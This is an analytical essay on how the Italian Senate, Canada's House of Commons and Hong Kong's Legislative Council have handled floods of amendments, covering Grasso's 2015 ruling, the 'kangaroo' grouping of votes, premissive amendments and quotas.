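According to the Senato della Repubblica record, Grasso based his ruling on rules 8 and 97, which let the president judge whether amendments are receivable and admissible, and on rule 55, which concerns the calendar. He rejected an easier argument, raised five days earlier by a senator named Russo, that the Northern League's electronic amendments carried no handwritten signatures. Grasso replied that nobody had made this objection in committee, where the Senate had accepted similar files and published them on its website. He also said that staff had finished numbering and ordering all 72 million amendments, so senators could have had the texts.

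The chair rules an amendment *inammissibile*, or inadmissible, after considering its content and finding something wrong with it. The committee's chair had already used this ground against amendments to the bill's first two articles. An amendment is *irricevibile*, roughly "not receivable", if the chair declines to accept it for consideration at all. A senator can contest a finding that an amendment strays from the subject, but if nobody has read the amendment, the senator can argue only about how many were filed. Raffaele Volpi of the League asked whether Grasso was excluding amendments regardless of merit because he had no time to read them. Grasso offered to repeat his reasons and added that the number was also abnormal.

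Late in the debate, Grasso himself confused the two terms when he mentioned the amendments "that have been admitted". Roberto Calderoli congratulated him on declaring them admissible. Grasso corrected this to "receivable", but Calderoli told him that the verbatim record would show otherwise and called the remark a Freudian slip.

The figures that senators used were rounded and don't quite add up:

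| Amendments | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Filed by Calderoli for the full chamber | 82,730,460 |
| Withdrawn before the ruling | About 11.5 million, according to Senator Paolo Romani |
| Refused | About 72 million |
| Left | 383,500 |

Blitz Quotidiano put the number refused at 75 million. About 380,000 of the 383,500 came from the committee, and senators had filed the other 3,500 in writing. Grasso confirmed that the refusal covered only the League's new amendments, so the other parties kept all of theirs.

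### Grasso's argument

His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The Senate has fixed 13 October for the final vote, and its president must keep to that date.
2. He must judge each amendment before the Senate votes on it, and he cannot examine 72 million in two weeks.
3. If he accepted them anyway, he would set a precedent that let anyone block parliament indefinitely.
4. He may therefore refuse them unread.

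The leaders of the party groups had set the date in conference, and the Senate had confirmed it in several votes. Carlo Martelli objected that the majority had therefore set the limit on its opponents. He said every senator has a right to file amendments, while finishing by a certain day is only the majority's wish. He added that rule 55 does not let the president cut amendments to fit the calendar, and suggested calling the group leaders back to settle the matter. Calderoli complained that the date had really come from the prime minister's office.

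This objection is serious. Two weeks allow time for about 20,000 amendments at a minute each, and a majority could reduce that number simply by bringing the final vote forward. But the date made no practical difference to this batch, which nobody could have finished reading even by the next election, so Grasso would have had a stronger case if he had not mentioned 13 October.

On the second premise, everybody accepted that one person could not read the whole batch. Senator Endrizzi of the Five Star Movement pointed out that staff had put all the amendments in order, and took this to mean that they had compared them. That probably goes too far, since a computer can sort amendments by the article they would change without assessing what they would do. Still, Grasso had options between reading everything and reading nothing. A clerk could have drawn 1,000 amendments at random and read them in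 about 17 hours. Suppose that all 1,000 had turned out to be near-copies from a few templates. If as much as 0.3 percent of the batch had been something else, the chance of such a result would have been only about 5 percent:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A sample like this could have shown that the batch was a flood, but it could not have ruled out real proposals, because 0.3 percent of 72 million is 216,000 amendments.

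The third premise concerns precedent, as did most of the criticism. Romani, Martelli and Loredana De Petris of the left-wing party SEL all asked where the limit was. Grasso pointed out that the Five Star Movement had filed a reasonable 117 amendments and said that the abnormality was the difference between 117 and 85 million. When senators from that party called this subjective, he answered that it could only be objective. He was right about this batch, but his answer would not help a president who had received 20,000 amendments.

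In fearing a precedent, Grasso assumed that senators would have to deal with accepted amendments one at a time. Romani recalled that at an earlier stage of the same reform they had used the "kangaroo", which disposes of similar amendments together. The day after the refusal, Blitz Quotidiano reported, Grasso made another large cut to the remaining amendments. Accepting the batch would therefore not necessarily have paralysed the Senate, although somebody would still have had to work out which of the 72 million amendments were alike.

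The remaining conclusion is that he could refuse them unread, even though some might be real proposals. Martelli compared this to treating a patient who is 50 kilos overweight by cutting off both legs. The danger was smaller than his comparison suggests. The League's committee amendments to the later articles survived, so the refusal could remove only ideas that had first appeared in September.

The League could also have identified those ideas itself. Renato Schifani, who supported the ruling, asked the League to name the seven to ten points it considered essential. Romani wanted the group leaders to meet so that Calderoli could mark the amendments worth examining, as they had already agreed for the first two articles. Grasso did ask Calderoli which amendments were important, but only about the 380,000 that remained after he had refused the 72 million.

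The presiding officer was probably right to refuse the batch, but a lack of time is too broad a reason, since it would also justify refusing sensible amendments. Finding that the amendments were near-copies, even from a sample, would have given him a narrower reason.

### Canada's written test

Canada's House of Commons adopted its test after several floods of amendments. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, later recalled that in 1999 the Reform Party filed more than 700 amendments against a treaty with the Nisga'a, an Indigenous nation in British Columbia. Some changed only a word or a semicolon, she said in remarks on openparliament.ca, which republishes Canadian debates. Her figure may be too high. In March 2000, according to the same site, a member complaining about 1,000 amendments to another bill quoted the leader of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec party, as saying the record was 471.

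A third bill, C-3, drew about 3,100 amendments. According to openparliament.ca, the chair rejected 156 of them, about 5 percent, as out of order. Ordinary checks removed few because a flood can consist entirely of correctly drafted amendments.

On 27 February 2001 Canada's House of Commons added a paragraph to the explanatory note on Standing Order 76.1(5), the rule on choosing amendments at the report stage. Proposed amendments at this stage are called "motions" in Canada. Under the new text, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Speaker will not select "a motion or series of motions of a repetitive, frivolous or vexatious nature", or motions that would merely prolong the stage unnecessarily. The Speaker is also to follow the practice of the British House of Commons.

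In the speech introducing the change, available on openparliament.ca, the government said its purpose was to "reconfirm" a power of selection that the Speaker already had. Stockwell's 1997 ruling in Toronto supports this, because he listed Ottawa among the places where the chair could select amendments. If so, the House was mainly using the note to tell the Speaker that it expected him to use the power against floods.

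The words in the note require different kinds of judgment. A clerk can check whether a motion is repetitive by comparing it with the others. Whether it is frivolous depends on what it would do, and sensible people may disagree about that. Deciding whether it is "vexatious" comes close to deciding why the member filed it, which is very hard to establish. The word "series" is perhaps the most useful, because a proposal to change a deadline to 31 days looks serious until the chair sees that the same member has also proposed 32, 33 and 34.

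On 21 March 2001, Speaker Peter Milliken explained how he would apply the note, in a statement published in the Canadian Parliamentary Review as *Speaker's Ruling* (Milliken, 2001). He said that earlier practice would continue. For example, the Speaker would not select motions that members had already presented in committee or that a committee had ruled out of order (quoted in openparliament.ca, 2006). In 2006 the chair left out many motions because they were identical to ones that a committee had defeated, or because members could have presented them there. An opponent who loses 500 votes in committee therefore cannot demand the same votes again in the full House.

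Milliken also said that he would continue not to give reasons for selecting some motions and not others. A later chair cited this policy but noted that Speakers had explained their selections on some exceptional occasions (openparliament.ca, 2013). The policy saves time and avoids an argument over every omission. It also means that members, though they know the criteria, often cannot tell which one the Speaker applied to their motions.

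### Bill C-50

This system came under pressure in 2023 when, by contemporary accounts, Conservative members filed nearly 20,000 amendments in committee to Bill C-50, the Canadian Sustainable Jobs Act. The governing Liberals said the Conservatives had used AI to write them, which the Conservatives denied.

The number alone doesn't settle the dispute. A few members and their staff would have had to do a remarkable amount of drafting to write that many by hand, but mail merge, which had been enough in Toronto, could have produced as many without a language model. The chair's later ruling did not mention AI and did not need to, because whether a motion is repetitive doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

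When the bill reached the report stage, there were 207 motions on the list. These were new motions, not a selection the Speaker had made from the earlier 20,000. Milliken's practice explains much of the drop, because it made refiling the committee amendments pointless. The bill had also changed in committee, which gave members new text to amend. One of the 207 motions would have restored clause 3.

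On 11 April 2024 the chair announced which motions on Bill C-50 the House would consider. According to the House of Commons (2024) record, Speakers most often select motions that delete a clause or further change one that the committee amended. Selection was difficult for this bill because members of the same party had filed several motions to amend the same lines, some of them only slightly different.

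If the House rejects one such proposal, such as a deadline of 20 days, it has not decided against another, such as 25 days. Once it accepts one, the other proposals for that line can no longer pass, because the House can amend a line only once. The chair had sometimes allowed a separate vote on each version. This time, where the 2001 note seemed to apply, the chair selected only one proposal per party for the same lines, as Milliken had done in February 2002.

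A count of the list in the ruling gives 70 motions left out and 137 selected. The record doesn't print the text of the 70, but their positions suggest what many of them were. Several runs of omitted motions come directly after a selected motion about a deadline:

| Motion selected | Its deadline | Motions left out directly after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No. 80 | 20 days | Nos. 81 to 89 |
| No. 91 | 30 days | Nos. 92 to 94 |
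| No. 97 | 80 days | Nos. 98 to 100 |
| No. 108 | 30 days | Nos. 109 to 111 |

The omitted motions affected the same lines, so they probably proposed other numbers of days. If so, the rule did what it should, because the House could still decide whether to change each deadline and did not have to vote on every proposed number. But the House lost some choice over the number. A member who wanted 45 days could vote only for or against 20. In most of these runs the chair seems to have kept the first motion on the list, which may not have been the one the party cared about most.

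Counting by party prevents a party with 100 members from filing 100 versions of the same change, as it could if the limit applied to each member.

The limit also depends on the bill, not on how much a party submits. A program could write a million versions of one line, and the chair would still select one. Members can partly get round this by amending different stretches of text. A ten-line clause has 55 of them: ten single lines, nine pairs of adjacent lines, eight groups of three and so on.

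10 × 11 ÷ 2 = 55

The ruling on Bill C-50 allowed separate motions to replace lines 13 to 15 of one page, line 13 alone, and lines 14 and 15, though different parties may have filed them. Someone could use overlapping ranges like these to produce many motions, but reaching thousands would be harder than with a template that allows unlimited versions of one line. The chair could still reject the whole series as repetitive.

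The chair and the clerks had only 207 motions to compare. Nobody could have compared 72 million by eye, so even with Canada's criteria Grasso would have needed some way to find out what the amendments contained. The criteria would still have helped. He could have had staff sort the League's amendments by the lines they affected, which they seem largely to have done already, and kept one for each set of lines. Calderoli would then have had an incentive to make each of those amendments a substantive one.

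### Who can overrule the chair

A member who thinks the chair has refused or selected badly can first ask the chair to reconsider, which sometimes works. In a case from the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken 2001*, a Canadian member complained that ten minutes was too little time to speak on the many motions Milliken had grouped into one debate. Milliken acknowledged "an element of subjectivity" in such decisions and looked at the group again, but the procedure had no check other than his willingness to do so.

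The chamber can change the rules. In March 2001, a member named Bachand objected to the new note's reference to British practice and asked Milliken to suspend it. Milliken replied that only the House could do that, according to the House of Commons' *The House and Its Members / Miscellaneous*. De Petris and Endrizzi wanted the Italian Senate's rules committee to deal with the gap Calderoli had exposed, and complained that the committee had not been meeting. These remedies are of limited use to an opposition, because the majority that wants the bill can usually outvote it on the rules as well.

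The remaining possibility is a court. Hong Kong's judges considered it after a 2012 filibuster against a bill that barred legislators from standing in a by-election for six months after they resigned. Two opponents filed 1,306 amendments and openly said they meant to delay the bill. One filed 1,232 of the amendments, which covered only six themes. The other 74 proposed improvements to the Chinese wording.

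By the early morning of 17 May, the debate on the clauses and amendments had lasted more than 33 hours. Jasper Tsang, the president of the Legislative Council, announced at 9 a.m. that it would end at noon. He relied on rule 92, which lets the president decide the procedure in any matter the rules do not cover. He ended the debate but did not refuse any amendments. Members then spent several days voting on them and defeated every one.

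Leung Kwok-hung, a legislator who had joined the filibuster, went to court the same day. The Court of Final Appeal dismissed his case in September 2014. *梁國雄「剪布」覆核 終院頒判詞*, a blog post by petertsangwc (2014), reproduces the full judgment. Leung argued that the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, gave him a right to take part in making laws and that Tsang had taken it away. The court held that the Basic Law gives the power to make laws to the council as an institution, not to its members individually. Leung's barrister, Martin Lee, accepted that the right Leung claimed did not include a right to filibuster.

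The judges were also worried about delay. If members could sue over the president's rulings, they could do so while a bill was still before the council, and its work would have to wait for hearings and appeals. The court did not put it this way, but a member who could no longer delay a bill by talking could file a lawsuit to delay it instead.

The court therefore held that judges may decide whether the president has a power, but not "the occasion or the manner" of its use. It found that the power to end a debate comes from the president's constitutional role of presiding over meetings, independently of rule 92. The judges could not consider whether Tsang had used that power properly.

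Lee had offered an alternative from Israel, where the high court claims the right to intervene if a defect "goes to the heart of the process". Hong Kong's judges thought this too imprecise and noted that Lee had cited no case in which the Israeli court had intervened on this ground. The Hong Kong test is clearer, but it protects members only against a president who claims a power that does not exist. If an Italian court applied it to Grasso's ruling, it could decide whether the Senate's rules let a president refuse amendments because of their number, but not whether 72 million or 500 was too many.

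The court left one exception for cases where a constitution makes a law valid only if the legislature follows a certain procedure. In 2019 Hong Kong's Court of First Instance dismissed challenges involving the Basic Law's requirement that at least half of the council's members be present at its meetings, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Judicial Decision* (2019).

### When the majority writes the criteria

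Hong Kong's legislature later gave its president an explicit power to select amendments. Changing the rules required a majority in each of two groups of legislators, those elected by geographical area and those elected mainly by professions and industries. The pro-democracy camp could block any change with its majority in the first group, until six of its members lost their seats after legal action by the government. The pro-Beijing camp then changed the rules before by-elections in March could restore the veto (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017).

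The president already had some power over floods of amendments before the 2017 rule changes made it more explicit. Legislators had filed 742 amendments to the 2017 budget bill, and under the test he applied, described in the Legislative Council annual report, he had to rule a large number of amendments from one member frivolous if they could serve no serious purpose except to use up time. The Council's *Rules of Procedure* now bar a "series of two or more amendments" that the chair considers frivolous or meaningless, much as Canada's note does.

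Another change went further. As tabled, the Legislative Council's *Resolution* (2017) let the president "select the amendments" to a bill or motion and combine those he considered related. He could ask members to explain their amendments before he decided. The resolution set no criteria for selecting amendments.

Before the vote, opponents and other members drafted 194 amendments to the proposals. The president, Andrew Leung, ruled 140 of them inadmissible, according to the Legislative Council's *Progress Report for the period October 2017 to July 2018* (2018). He may have had good legal grounds for each ruling, but the arrangement was awkward because he was deciding which amendments the council would consider when several of the proposals would increase his own powers.

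The same report records a concern that parts of the package widened the powers of the president and committee chairs without saying how they should use them. Its examples are other rules, but the power to select amendments had the same weakness. Chung's *Legco approves rule book changes after dramatic debate* reports that the council passed the changes on 15 December 2017, the same day 11 pro-democracy members were thrown out of the chamber for disrupting the debate.

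The following year Andrew Leung accepted 24 of 75 opposition amendments to a bill on a border checkpoint for the new high-speed railway. The South China Morning Post reported that he considered the other 51 outside the bill's scope or contrary to the rules. Opposition members complained that the tighter rules had eroded the council's role in making laws. The figures are weak evidence for this complaint, because the president could already reject irrelevant amendments before 2017. But under the 2014 judgment, the members who filed the 51 could not have asked a court to decide whether his rejections were correct.

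## Grouping similar amendments into one vote

The Italian Senate had been rejecting similar amendments in groups for 19 years when Pietro Grasso refused Roberto Calderoli's amendments in 2015. Italians call the method the kangaroo (*canguro*) because the chamber jumps over votes. Blitz Quotidiano defined it as a rule under which, once senators reject one amendment, very similar ones fall without a vote. In late July 2014, at an earlier stage of the same constitutional reform, the kangaroo let the Senate skip about 1,400 amendments, according to VareseNews' *Riforma del Senato, spunta il canguro* (2014). Voting on them at one minute each would have taken more than 23 hours.

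Senators still vote under this method, which they did not do when Grasso refused Calderoli's batch. But the presiding officer has to decide which amendments are similar enough to share a result, and a mistake can remove a proposal that nobody has considered.

### How the kangaroo works

The procedure described in Ciaurro (2015), in *L'emendamento premissivo omnibus*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff put the amendments in voting order. They follow the text of the bill from top to bottom, and where several amendments affect the same passage, those furthest from the original come first.
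2. They look for amendments that begin with the same words.
3. The president puts only the shared words to the vote.
4. If the chamber rejects the shared words, every amendment that contains them falls, however it continues. If the chamber approves them, it goes on to vote on the different endings.

Here is an invented example. A bill says that regional councils elect the senators, and five amendments would replace that sentence:

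- A: Citizens elect the senators on the same day as the regional council.
- B: Citizens elect the senators on the first Sunday in May.
- C: Citizens elect the senators on the first Sunday in June.
- D: Citizens elect the senators by postal ballot.
- E: Citizens elect the senators from a list approved by the regional council.

The president puts "Citizens elect the senators" to the vote. If it fails, that one vote disposes of all five amendments. Larger groups save more votes. When the Chamber of Deputies, Italy's lower house, first used the method in December 1991, its president sorted more than 1,500 amendments into three groups and put the common part of each to the vote.

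Grouping the amendments in this example could also defeat one that a majority supports. Suppose that 35 of 100 senators want direct elections on any terms, 45 oppose them, and 20 would accept them only with the approved list in version E. In five separate votes, A to D fail and E passes by 55 to 45. In a single vote on the shared words, the 20 cannot be sure of getting the list. If they vote no, the shared words fail by 65 to 35, and version E fails with them.

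Whether the 20 are right to worry depends on whether the shared words can work as law by themselves, a distinction Ciaurro draws. Approving an incomplete phrase has no effect unless the chamber also approves one of the endings, so the 20 can safely vote yes. But "Citizens elect the senators" is a complete rule, so approving it would change the bill at once, and the endings would only add detail. A president could remove the problem by announcing that a yes vote only opens the votes on the endings.

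### A power to change the order of votes

The Senate's rules do not mention the kangaroo. After senators protested its use in July 2014, Grasso called a meeting of the rules committee. Senato della Repubblica's *Giunte e Commissioni* (2014) shows that he could cite little written law for it. Rule 102(4) lets the president change the order of votes for economy or clarity. Rule 100(8) concerns inadmissible amendments and the tidying of the final text. When Calderoli asked why Rule 100(8) was there at all, Grasso answered that it served essentially to reinforce Rule 102(4).

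Loredana De Petris objected that rule 102(4) deals only with the order of votes. Her objection seems right, because a president who never puts an amendment to the vote is removing a vote rather than reordering it.

Grasso therefore relied mainly on precedent. The rules committee had accepted the kangaroo on 17 July 1996, and the Senate had used it the next day. Maurizio Buccarella of the Five Star Movement pointed out that the 1996 decision concerned a decree-law, which has a 60-day deadline. The constitutional reform had no deadline and would take effect only from 2018. Grasso replied that the Senate had also used the kangaroo on constitutional bills in 2002 and 2004, and that a majority of the group leaders had made this bill urgent by setting a timetable.

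The Chamber of Deputies has written rules for grouped votes that limit the president's power. For example, party groups can flag amendments that must get a vote. De Petris said the rules also exclude constitutional bills. Senator Zeller argued that the Senate's president has a much broader power because the Senate's rules contain no such limits. This argument is weak, because if the Senate never granted the power, it had no reason to limit it. Senator Palma, who favoured the kangaroo, warned that a reading like Zeller's would give the president almost absolute power.

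De Petris, Buccarella and Vincenzo Santangelo proposed replacing the words "the so-called kangaroo rule" with a narrower power to rule out repetitive amendments that changed nothing. This power would have resembled Canada's written test. It would not have covered the five amendments in the example, because each of them changes the law. The committee rejected the proposal by ten votes to three, with one abstention. It then confirmed, by ten votes to four, that the president may use "the so-called kangaroo rule" even for constitutional bills, without defining the rule.

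### Shared words and similar ideas

An important safeguard of grouping by exact text is that every amendment that falls contains words the members have just rejected. Anyone can check this. Before the vote, a clerk can search the file for the shared words and give senators a list of the affected amendments.

That apparently did not happen in 2014. Calderoli accepted the kangaroo in principle but complained that one jump had covered more than 600 pages and that, as far as he knew, Grasso had not said beforehand which amendments would fall. When Santangelo asked for more information, Grasso replied that nobody could foresee every possible turn of a sitting. He was right about a whole day's voting, but a search is enough to list the amendments that could fall with the next vote.

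The shared words also have to express the substance of the amendments. *La fase emendativa del procedimento di revisione costituzionale in Senato* (Piccirilli, 2025) quotes a July 2025 speech in which Andrea Giorgis of the Democratic Party told the Senate's president that putting a definite article to the vote would make "hundreds and hundreds of amendments" fall. Rule 102(5) suggests a remedy. It lets the Senate vote on a text in parts if each part has its own logical meaning and legal effect, which "the" does not. But applied strictly, the same test would also bar votes on incomplete phrases, and those votes are safer for senators who support only one of the endings.

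A slightly looser kind of grouping deals with amendments that differ only in a number. *Tutto in un voto (premissivo)!* (Piccirilli, 2015) describes the procedure in rule 85(8) of the Chamber of Deputies, which Piccirilli considers the kangaroo in its proper sense. The president calls a vote on the figure furthest from the bill's, then on some figures in between, and finally on the nearest. If a bill sets a fine of €1,000 and opponents propose every amount from €1,001 to €2,000, the president could hold votes on €2,000, €1,800, €1,600, €1,400, €1,200 and €1,001. Six votes would replace 1,000, and no skipped figure would be more than €100 from one that members could vote on. Members would lose the choice between €1,610 and €1,620, but that difference is unlikely to matter to many of them.

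Grouping by idea is much riskier. Ciaurro describes votes on a principle that several amendments have in common even though their texts differ. Two more invented amendments show what can go wrong:

- F: The voters of each region choose its senators at the ballot box.
- G: The voters of each region may remove a senator whom the council has elected.

F repeats the idea of A to E in other words. G also gives voters a say over senators, but someone who opposes direct elections could well support it. A search for "Citizens elect the senators" would find neither F nor G, so the chamber would have to hold two more votes. A president who grouped all seven amendments as proposals for popular control would save both votes but remove G before anyone had considered it. Grouping by idea can therefore lose proposals, though grouping by exact wording tends to leave too many votes.

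De Petris said that this second kind of error had already occurred in July 2014, when some of the amendments that fell had independent content and did not belong to any series. The record gives no examples, so it is hard to judge how many she meant. Senator Bruno, who defended the president's power, also wanted him to use it first on amendments that really formed a series.

At the end of the same meeting, Luigi Zanda went further and proposed that every remaining amendment on direct elections should fall, even if it concerned another part of the bill, because the Senate had repeatedly rejected the idea. Calderoli urged great caution, because an amendment must be considered as a whole. Grasso said that an earlier vote disposes of a later amendment only if the two correspond in content and place in the text. Under this test, which is stricter than Zanda's, an amendment to the transitional provisions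 that would have citizens elect the senators only once, for example, would not fall.

### Amendments that resist grouping

Someone who knows how the chamber groups amendments can write them to avoid being grouped. Under exact grouping, the number of votes depends on the number of different openings. One vote can dispose of 8,000 amendments that begin the same way, but if they have 2,000 openings with four endings each, the chamber needs at least 2,000 votes. A program like Calderoli's can produce that many openings with hardly any extra work, because 11 two-way choices of wording give 2,048 versions.

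A cruder trick is to move the variable part to the front, as in "On the first Sunday in May, citizens elect the senators." This fools a president who compares only how amendments begin, but not one who looks for shared words anywhere in the text. Replacing "citizens elect" with "voters choose" fools both. A submitter can also spread the same proposal over several articles, which helps if the president follows Grasso's rule about place.

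Opponents have tried changing where amendments sit in the bill. In November 1995, members of the Chamber of Deputies filed about 1,500 amendments as new articles before article 1, which would normally have come to a vote first. The chamber's president said she would look at their substance and would not hold a vote before article 1 on those that really dealt with the bill's existing provisions. In March 2009, senators filed about 1,609 amendments of the same form to a bill on end-of-life care. The Senate quickly rejected them with the kangaroo, Ciaurro reports.

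Changing the wording is more effective because a search no longer finds the similar amendments, and a language model can now write paraphrases in any number. The president can then either hold thousands of votes or start grouping amendments by idea. The pressure to group by idea is strong, and this puts serious amendments from uninvolved members at risk of being grouped with the paraphrases.

### Approving a summary first

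The majority can also write amendments to suit the voting order. A premissive amendment adds a new article, numbered 01, before article 1, and the chamber votes on it before anything else in the bill. Such articles usually state a law's aims or define its terms. But if the chamber approves one that states what the law will contain, every later amendment that contradicts it lapses, because a chamber cannot adopt two incompatible rules.

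This is almost the reverse of the kangaroo, in which amendments fall because the chamber has rejected something they contain. Italian newspapers nevertheless called the best-known case a "super-kangaroo". In January 2015 the Senate was debating the *Italicum*, a new electoral law for the Chamber of Deputies, and faced some 47,000 amendments. One of them, number 01.103, came from a single Democratic Party senator, Stefano Esposito. It summarised the parties' agreement on the law in nine points. For example, parties would need 3 percent of the vote to win seats, and a list with at least 40 percent would receive 340 seats. If no list reached 40 percent, the two largest would compete in a second round.

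The Senate approved it on 21 January. Any amendment proposing a different threshold then lapsed, because the new article had fixed the threshold at 3 percent. Press reports put the number of lapsed amendments at about 35,000. Piccirilli quickly counted the amendments that the Senate's staff had listed as lapsed in an annex to that day's record, and found 1,874. The Esposito amendment removed about three-quarters of the flood by the press figure, but about 4 percent by Piccirilli's. Ciaurro, writing two months later, cited Piccirilli's article but still gave the figure of 35,000, without explaining the discrepancy. Piccirilli's number is better supported because anyone can check it against the list, though the list for one day might not include everything that lapsed.

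Critics worry more about the loss of choice than about the number. Nine separate points allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of yes and no, but senators had a single vote on all nine. A senator who liked the 3 percent threshold but not the 340 seats had no way to express that.

The Senate's rules offered two ways to avoid this, and the majority blocked both. Stefano Candiani of the Northern League asked for a separate vote on each point. The Senate decides such requests by a show of hands, so the senators who wanted the amendment passed whole decided whether to divide it. In the Chamber of Deputies the president decides alone, and Piccirilli is sure the text would have been split there.

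The other way was to amend the amendment. Nobody had done so before the deadline, probably because a proposal from one senator with no co-signatories had attracted little attention. On 20 January Calderoli invoked rule 100(5), which lets eight senators file further amendments during a sitting. The chair acknowledged the rule but said the Senate had not applied it for four legislatures. The chair then put the question to the chamber, which voted against Calderoli.

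If the Senate had rejected the Esposito amendment, nothing else would have lapsed. Ciaurro agrees, because rejecting a bundle does not show which part of it members disliked. A majority can therefore try the technique without risking its other amendments. Approval created a different risk, because the rest of the bill still contained the old provisions and the Senate had to pass further amendments to bring them into line. The chair warned that if one of those had failed, the whole electoral law would have "exploded".

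The constitutional lawyer Massimo Villone, quoted by Ciaurro, argued that by this logic a majority could put a summary in front of any bill and silence the opposition at once. Article 72 of the Italian constitution requires parliament to approve bills article by article. Piccirilli still considered the Esposito amendment apparently lawful, though unusual, partly because this bill had only three articles and nearly all of its electoral provisions were in the first. Ciaurro also thought the amendment formally admissible, but hoped it would not become a precedent.

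### The Cociancich amendment and the secret votes

Eight months later the Senate used a similar technique on the constitutional reform. On 30 September 2015, the day after Grasso refused Calderoli's millions of amendments, senators approved amendment 1.203 by Roberto Cociancich of the Democratic Party. It replaced text in article 1 and made competing amendments to that article lapse. Bargiacchi (2015), in *Chi di emendamento ferisce di subemendamento non perisce*, compares it with the Esposito amendment. Both arrived close to the deadline, so opponents had little time to find them among the other amendments and propose changes to them, and nobody did.

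A few minutes after the vote, Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement tried to use rule 100(5), which also covers amendments connected with one the Senate has already approved. The chair refused any that repeated amendments the vote had just removed. In January, the chair had given Calderoli a different reason, that the rule might be obsolete. Bargiacchi argues that the approved text was new and so gave senators something new to amend. The chair's concern is understandable, since eight senators could otherwise have brought back the lapsed amendments one by one. But the chair could have refused repetitions and still allowed changes to Cociancich's own wording, which opponents had hardly had time to study.

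According to contemporary accounts, senators would have voted in secret on several of the lapsed amendments, while the vote on the Cociancich amendment was open. The Senate votes in secret on certain subjects, and secrecy matters most when a party is divided, as the Democratic Party was over this reform. In a secret vote, its dissenters could have helped defeat part of the bill without their leaders knowing who they were.

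The parties had already argued about this in the rules committee in July 2014. Zanda wanted secret votes only where the rules strictly required them. Calderoli suspected that the proposals to make more amendments lapse were meant to cancel secret votes the president had already granted, which he said would be unacceptable. Zanda denied that he wanted to abolish secret voting.

The order of the votes in 2015 could have changed the outcome as well as shortened the sitting, because a senator who would have rebelled in a secret vote may well have followed the party in an open one. The defence that the Senate had settled the question and had no reason to vote on it again, openly or in secret, is convincing only if the form of the vote made no difference.

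### From the full chamber to committees

The next dispute was over the use of the kangaroo in committees. In 2017, while still president of the Senate, Grasso wrote to a committee chair that committees had used it very rarely, either when members generally raised no objection or when the full chamber was about to take up the bill.

Alberto Balboni cited this letter on the evening of 20 May 2025, when the constitutional affairs committee he chaired was examining a constitutional bill to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors. He was also the bill's rapporteur, the member who guides it through committee. The chamber was due to begin debating the bill on 11 June, and Balboni announced that he would use the kangaroo to finish in time, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Giunte e Commissioni* (2025). He expected it to have a modest effect because most of the series were small.

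Giorgis replied that the majority had first set the date and was now using it to justify any method of speeding up the work. Opponents had said much the same about Grasso's deadline in 2015. The objection is stronger here because one of the letter's two conditions was a date the majority could set by itself.

Giorgis also mentioned an arrangement that the committee had been using until then. The opposition had agreed to discuss several amendments together, even when they were not identical, with one explanation of vote for the whole set but a separate vote on each amendment. Suppose that each round of explanations takes forty minutes, as it can in the full chamber, and each vote one minute. Ten amendments would then take:

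| Method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Separate speeches and separate votes | 410 minutes |
| Joint speeches and separate votes | 50 minutes |
| Joint speeches and one vote | 41 minutes |

Grouping the speeches saves six hours, and grouping the votes as well saves another nine minutes. The kangaroo therefore adds little for small series like those Balboni described, if the opposition cooperates. With 1,000 amendments, the separate votes alone would take almost 17 hours, and an opposition that wants to delay a bill can stop agreeing to joint speeches.

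The announcement ended the cooperation for the evening. Opposition senators left their seats and crowded around the chair's bench while Balboni declared two amendments rejected. He then suspended the kangaroo so that the senators could take the matter to the Senate's president, and he annulled the two votes and held them again.

The opposition had asked for a meeting of the rules committee to challenge Balboni's conduct. The committee met on 27 May for nearly four hours and issued an official opinion approving that conduct. Under the opinion, the president may use the kangaroo for constitutional bills. A committee chair may also use it, "according to the prudent judgment" of that chair and in view of the date set for the full chamber. Piccirilli (2025) points out that only the majority voted for the opinion.

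The parties' positions had also reversed. The Democratic Party supported using the kangaroo on a constitutional bill in 2014, when it was in government, but in 2025 it questioned whether the precedents from those years applied.

### A rule without a definition

Piccirilli finds little that is new in the 2025 opinion beyond the extension to committees. His main criticism concerns the words "kangaroo rule". Opinions of the rules committee count as a source of parliamentary law, and he argues that the phrase "means absolutely nothing precise". People have used it for several procedures with quite different effects:

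| Procedure | What members vote on | What falls without a vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common text | Words that several amendments share | If the words fail, every amendment containing them |
| Graduated series | The furthest figure, some in between and the nearest | The figures in between that the chair skips |
| Common principle | An idea expressed in different texts | If the idea fails, amendments the chair considers to express it |
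| Premissive article | A new opening article | If it passes, every amendment that contradicts it |

Lucio Malan, who drafted the opinion, was willing to replace the nickname with a description. Senate president Ignazio La Russa saw no need, because he considered the term fully established in parliamentary jargon and the specialist literature. The opinion cites the committee's decisions of 1996 and 2014.

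Precedent answers the claim that the majority invented a power in 2025. It answers Piccirilli poorly, because the 2014 decision also used the nickname without defining it, and the earlier uses did not all follow the same procedure. A senator who reads the opinion still cannot tell whether the chair may group amendments only by shared wording or also by shared ideas. On 1 July Giorgis asked La Russa to state his criterion and challenged any senator to predict what La Russa would put to the vote.

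The Senate approved the justice bill on 22 July 2025 by 106 votes to 61, with 11 abstentions, according to ANSA's *Italian Senate approves constitutional amendment to reform the judiciary* (2025). Piccirilli writes that no earlier constitutional bill had completed its first round of votes in both houses unchanged. The kangaroo procedure probably had little to do with the lack of changes. Opposition senators had complained from the start that the government would accept no amendments, and on 20 May the committee voted on amendments one at a time and rejected each one.

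## Quotas, time limits and priorities chosen by the submitter

A quota limits how many items each submitter or party may have considered. The chamber only has to count amendments, whereas grouping them requires it to decide which ones are alike. If a party may put ten amendments to a vote, it makes no difference whether it filed 20 or 20 million, or whether a program wrote them. The party picks the ten, and it probably knows better than anyone else which of its proposals matter. Pietro Grasso asked Roberto Calderoli which of his amendments were important only after refusing 72 million of them, whereas a quota would have required Calderoli to decide that first.

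### Flagging in the Italian Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber of Deputies adopted a quota of this kind in 1997 to limit the power of its own president. Rule 85(8) lets the president reduce the number of votes on amendments. Fuccaro describes the most drastic method, the summary vote, in *Le regole parlamentari tra diritto e politica*. The president picks a passage of the bill, and the chamber votes on it before any of its amendments. Members vote on the amendments only if the passage loses, because all of them fall if it wins.

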